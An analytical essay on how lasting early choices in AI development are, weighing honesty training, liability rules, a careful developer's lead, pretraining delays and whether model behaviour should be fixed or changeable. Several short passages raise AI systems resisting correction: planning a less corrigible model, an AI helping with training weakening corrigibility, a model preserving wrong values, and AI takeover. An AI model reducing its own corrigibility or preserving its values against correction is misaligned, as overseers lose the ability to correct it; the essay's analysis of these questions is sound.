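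MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) analyse value in a similar way in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. The significance of a feature of the world is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence is how long it lasts. Its contingency is how much of that value depends on somebody's decision, which requires working out what would have happened otherwise.

### How long a difference lasts

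Suppose a lineage keeps a trait with probability 0.99 in each generation. Its chance of keeping the trait for 100 generations is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. If the probability is 0.9, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Doubling the number of systems that start with a trait can at most double the chance that it lasts 100 generations, while raising the per-generation probability from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a lineage almost 14,000 times as likely to keep it that long.

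Nobody knows the true rate for any trait that matters. If 0.9 and 0.99 are equally likely, the chance of lasting 100 generations is about 18 percent, almost all of it from the 0.99 case. Using the average rate, 0.945, would give 0.3 percent. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* finds that such uncertainty strengthens the case for trying to improve the far future. But the case may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people consider a poor basis for decisions.

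Tarsney also asks how long the world would have gone without the trait if nobody had intervened. Let a be the chance per generation of losing the trait, and b the chance of gaining it anyway. Compare a population that starts with the trait and one that starts without it. After one generation, the first has it with probability 1 − a and the second with probability b, so the difference is 1 − a − b. Each later generation multiplies the difference by the same factor. If a is 1 percent and b is 2 percent, only 4.8 percent of the original difference remains after 100 generations. Adding up the differences over all generations gives:

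expected extra generations with the trait = 1 / (a + b)

Selection for a trait raises b, and selection against it raises a, so strong selection in either direction makes the effect of an intervention fade sooner. The best starting conditions to shape are therefore traits that competition barely affects, and conventions or rules that are hard to leave once most competitors have adopted them.

### Three candidates

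The table applies this formula in years instead of generations. It then multiplies the result by how much a project raises the chance that a feature is present at the start, and by the share of AI systems it affects. The inputs are invented to illustrate the method.

| Project | Rise in initial chance | Share of systems affected | Yearly chance of loss | Yearly chance of gaining it anyway | Extra years, averaged over all systems |
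|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty in a widely copied model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.38 |
| A liability rule | 5% | 100% | 3% | 5% | 0.63 |
| A larger share for a careful developer | 100% | 5% | 40% | 10% | 0.10 |

The liability rule ranks first here, although the campaign for it will probably fail. If both yearly rates for honesty were 10 percent, honesty would gain 0.75 years and rank first instead. A year of honesty may be worth more or less than a year of the liability rule, so the last column isn't enough to decide between them.

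A developer can immediately start training a model to be more honest, without anyone's permission. It may have to repeat the training often, since a leading open model can lose its place within a year. Customers would probably demand some kinds of honesty anyway, such as accurate reports on whether a program works. The developer makes more difference by training for kinds of honesty that customers can't easily check, provided that doing so loses few sales.

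A liability rule applies to every lineage in a country, so careful developers don't lose business to careless domestic rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety regulations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with this proposal in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he and Amodei both think liability can't ensure safety by itself. Existing law already makes companies liable for much of this harm, so the most useful campaign may be to stop legislatures from weakening it. The rule could also do harm if only the largest companies could afford the damages, because fewer founding lineages would survive.

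Market share is the easiest of the three to lose. Its value also depends on whether the developer stays careful and whether other companies copy more than the developer's products.

### Whether a careful developer should lead

Claude's constitution describes Anthropic's strategy as a "calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this could make the whole industry safer through a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its analyses of risk can help the public oversee AI. Good practices also attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports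 that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

Amodei thinks that a leading company can influence others more strongly, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. This influence doesn't require later models to descend from Anthropic's, because competitors can imitate a practice without copying a model. A founder effect would add to the influence, since the leader's models might supply most of the agents in early markets and much of the text on which other models train.

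Anthropic also argues against pausing AI development alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this argument as the main justification for a major revision of the policy in February 2026. The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

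Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrates the argument with numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

This calculation omits the effect of an extra competitor on everyone's speed. Suppose the careful company has a one in three chance of finishing first if it competes, and none if it doesn't. Competing raises the overall chance of success from 60 to about 67 percent. But if the added competition leaves every company less time to prepare, and this lowers every company's chance of success by more than 7 points, the careful company has made things worse by joining. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race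 towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei accepts that a company can still encourage good practices from second place, though less powerfully.

A leader is also subject to the selection pressures it hopes to resist. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The change may have been reasonable, but it shows that competitive pressure can alter a company's rules even when the company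 sought the lead in order to influence how others compete.

Some evidence supports the other side. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. GovAI also notes Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

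Leads may also be too short to use. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company had a 70 percent chance of keeping first place in each half-year, it would have only a 17 percent chance of holding it continuously for two and a half years. A short lead could still matter if it came just as businesses were choosing a standard, but a company can't easily control that timing.

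### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. The delay gave up part of Anthropic's lead, and six weeks is almost half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

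The delay will probably do little to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the estimate and considers it slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggests that the law could require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested 14-day and 60-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 37 days and the 60-day wait by only 126, because researchers could continue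 with an earlier AI that was almost as good.

These delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain before AI reaches critical capabilities. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that this time could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Amodei saw little use for a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) likens Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping.

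Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

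The delay could help shape starting conditions in ways that forecasts of when capabilities arrive don't capture. Six more weeks of work could improve the values of a model that many later systems learn from. Better security would make it harder for thieves to copy the weights, remove the safeguards and start a new lineage. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders would need to know the original schedule to tell how much Anthropic gave up.

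### Fixing traits early or keeping them changeable

A developer that can influence a starting condition also has to decide how hard it should be to change later. Suppose a rule has a 60 percent chance of being good, worth 1 a year, and a 40 percent chance of being bad, worth −1 a year. If nobody can change it for 100 years, its expected value is 20. If a review after 20 years would repeal a bad rule with probability 80 percent and a good one with probability 20 percent, a good rule is worth 84 on average and a bad one −36, so the expected value rises to 36. In this example, making the rule unchangeable is better only if the developer is more than 80 percent sure that it is good.

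The review has to be competent, though. If competitors captured it, so that it repealed 80 percent of good rules and 20 percent of bad ones, the expected value would fall to −12. Keeping a rule changeable therefore helps only if the people who can change it are fairly free from the pressures the rule restrains.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* applies this choice to model specs. If the four kinds of inertia tend to preserve current behaviour, developers should try to establish behaviour that would be good at almost any level of AI ability and in almost any economy. Forethought suggests impartiality between small groups and deep, consistent honesty, but finds few other examples. Even corrigibility, which means letting people correct an AI and shut it down, may not qualify. It could help a dictator who controlled the AI, and it might one day prevent AI systems from acting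 better than people would.

Forethought therefore recommends that developers prepare ways to change important behaviour before they need them. A company that might later want a less corrigible model could write an alternative spec now, consult its staff and prepare training data and tests. It could then train a small model for internal use and release it to a few customers. This preparation matters most if AI progress becomes very fast. But making corrigibility easy to reduce also makes it easy for a reckless manager, or an AI helping with training, to reduce it, and Forethought doesn't examine this risk.

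The other recommendation is to look for "wet cement" moments, when AI gains a new ability or role and nobody has yet settled how it should behave. Models rarely deal with other people on a user's behalf, and they behave inconsistently when they do. When running a vending machine, for example, Claude might give an overly generous discount to someone who asks nicely, or drive an extremely hard bargain. Nobody has settled how far users may tell an agent to mislead strangers, either. Cameras raise similar issues, because a model that sees someone's room can infer things the person never chose to reveal.

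These are promising places to intervene because the first convention to form may be hard to displace. Developers would have to act before many agents start bargaining with one another. They could use simulations to test whether honest offers and bluffing are both stable conventions.

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, proposes broader ways to keep options open, such as preventing AI-assisted coups and delaying claims to resources in space. It also proposes ways to steer events in a better direction, such as building AI with good moral character, improving how people vote and giving rights to digital beings. MacAskill wants many AIs to be uncertain about morality and willing to reflect on it, because an AI that reasons well can correct its mistakes, whereas one with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them.

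MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless they are renewed, as Jefferson wanted for constitutions. Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite network, began on temporary terms, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks expiry especially suits laws on AI rights and space resources, because nobody yet knows what those laws should be.

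A fixed number of years may be a bad way to set when laws on AI expire. If companies replaced their agents daily, a law with a 20-year term would govern about 7,300 generations of agents before its first review. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have performed a certain amount of computation. That would bring the review forward if progress accelerated, though legislators might then have only months to prepare for it.

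### Ignorance about long-run effects

The method requires people to know whether a lasting change would be good. Tarsney notes that experts often forecast politics and economics poorly, and that history has few examples of people correctly predicting the effects of their actions centuries ahead. Some institutions may have several stable forms, so that an early change would last, but people may not know which institutions those are. Tarsney considers this ignorance a more serious obstacle than a lack of power, because someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could almost certainly find a way to improve the far future.

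*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* accepts that events this century could have persistent effects but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. For example, signing a space treaty now might prevent countries from signing a better one that advanced AI could help write. Immortal rulers might entrench their mistakes or have time to learn from them.

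In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that people who apply this scepticism selectively are inconsistent. He notes that AI systems that took over from humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future must believe that human civilisation would be better, so they can't also claim that nobody can compare the long-run value of different civilisations.

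That reply shows that some comparisons are reasonable, but a specific liability rule is much harder to judge than an AI takeover. Still, someone choosing a liability rule only has to judge whether it would help during a few decades of strong competition, not predict the next thousand years, and a review could correct some mistakes. Researchers can also learn more by starting simulated markets with different founders and measuring how often each trait survives.

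### Who may choose

Even a well-informed developer may have no right to choose values or laws for everyone else. Forethought considers "empowering responsible actors" as a strategy, and MacAskill gives an argument for it that also supports letting one careful group lead. Suppose a good future requires the right decision on three issues. If three groups each decide one issue and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 22 percent. A single ruler who has a 40 percent chance of being right on all three issues, and is otherwise wrong on all three, is less likely to be right on any given issue but more likely to achieve the good future.

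The argument assumes that the worst future has zero value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that a future could be worse than nothing, for example if people ignored the suffering of digital beings. If, in the same example, the good future is worth 1, a future with all three decisions wrong is worth −1, and a mixture is worth 0, the expected value is −0.2 under the ruler and about 0.15 under the separate groups.

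MacAskill is also wary of empowering anyone in this way, because people who seek power for good purposes may use it badly once they have it, and may be wrong about who is responsible. These doubts are strongest when a group decides that it is the most responsible actor. MacAskill therefore prefers projects that other people also want to succeed over ones that increase one group's share of influence by reducing theirs. Customers can choose an honest model, and voters can remove legislators who pass a bad liability rule. A company that tries to lead because it trusts its own judgement has a much weaker mandate, particularly if its lead lets it choose defaults for people who never used its products.
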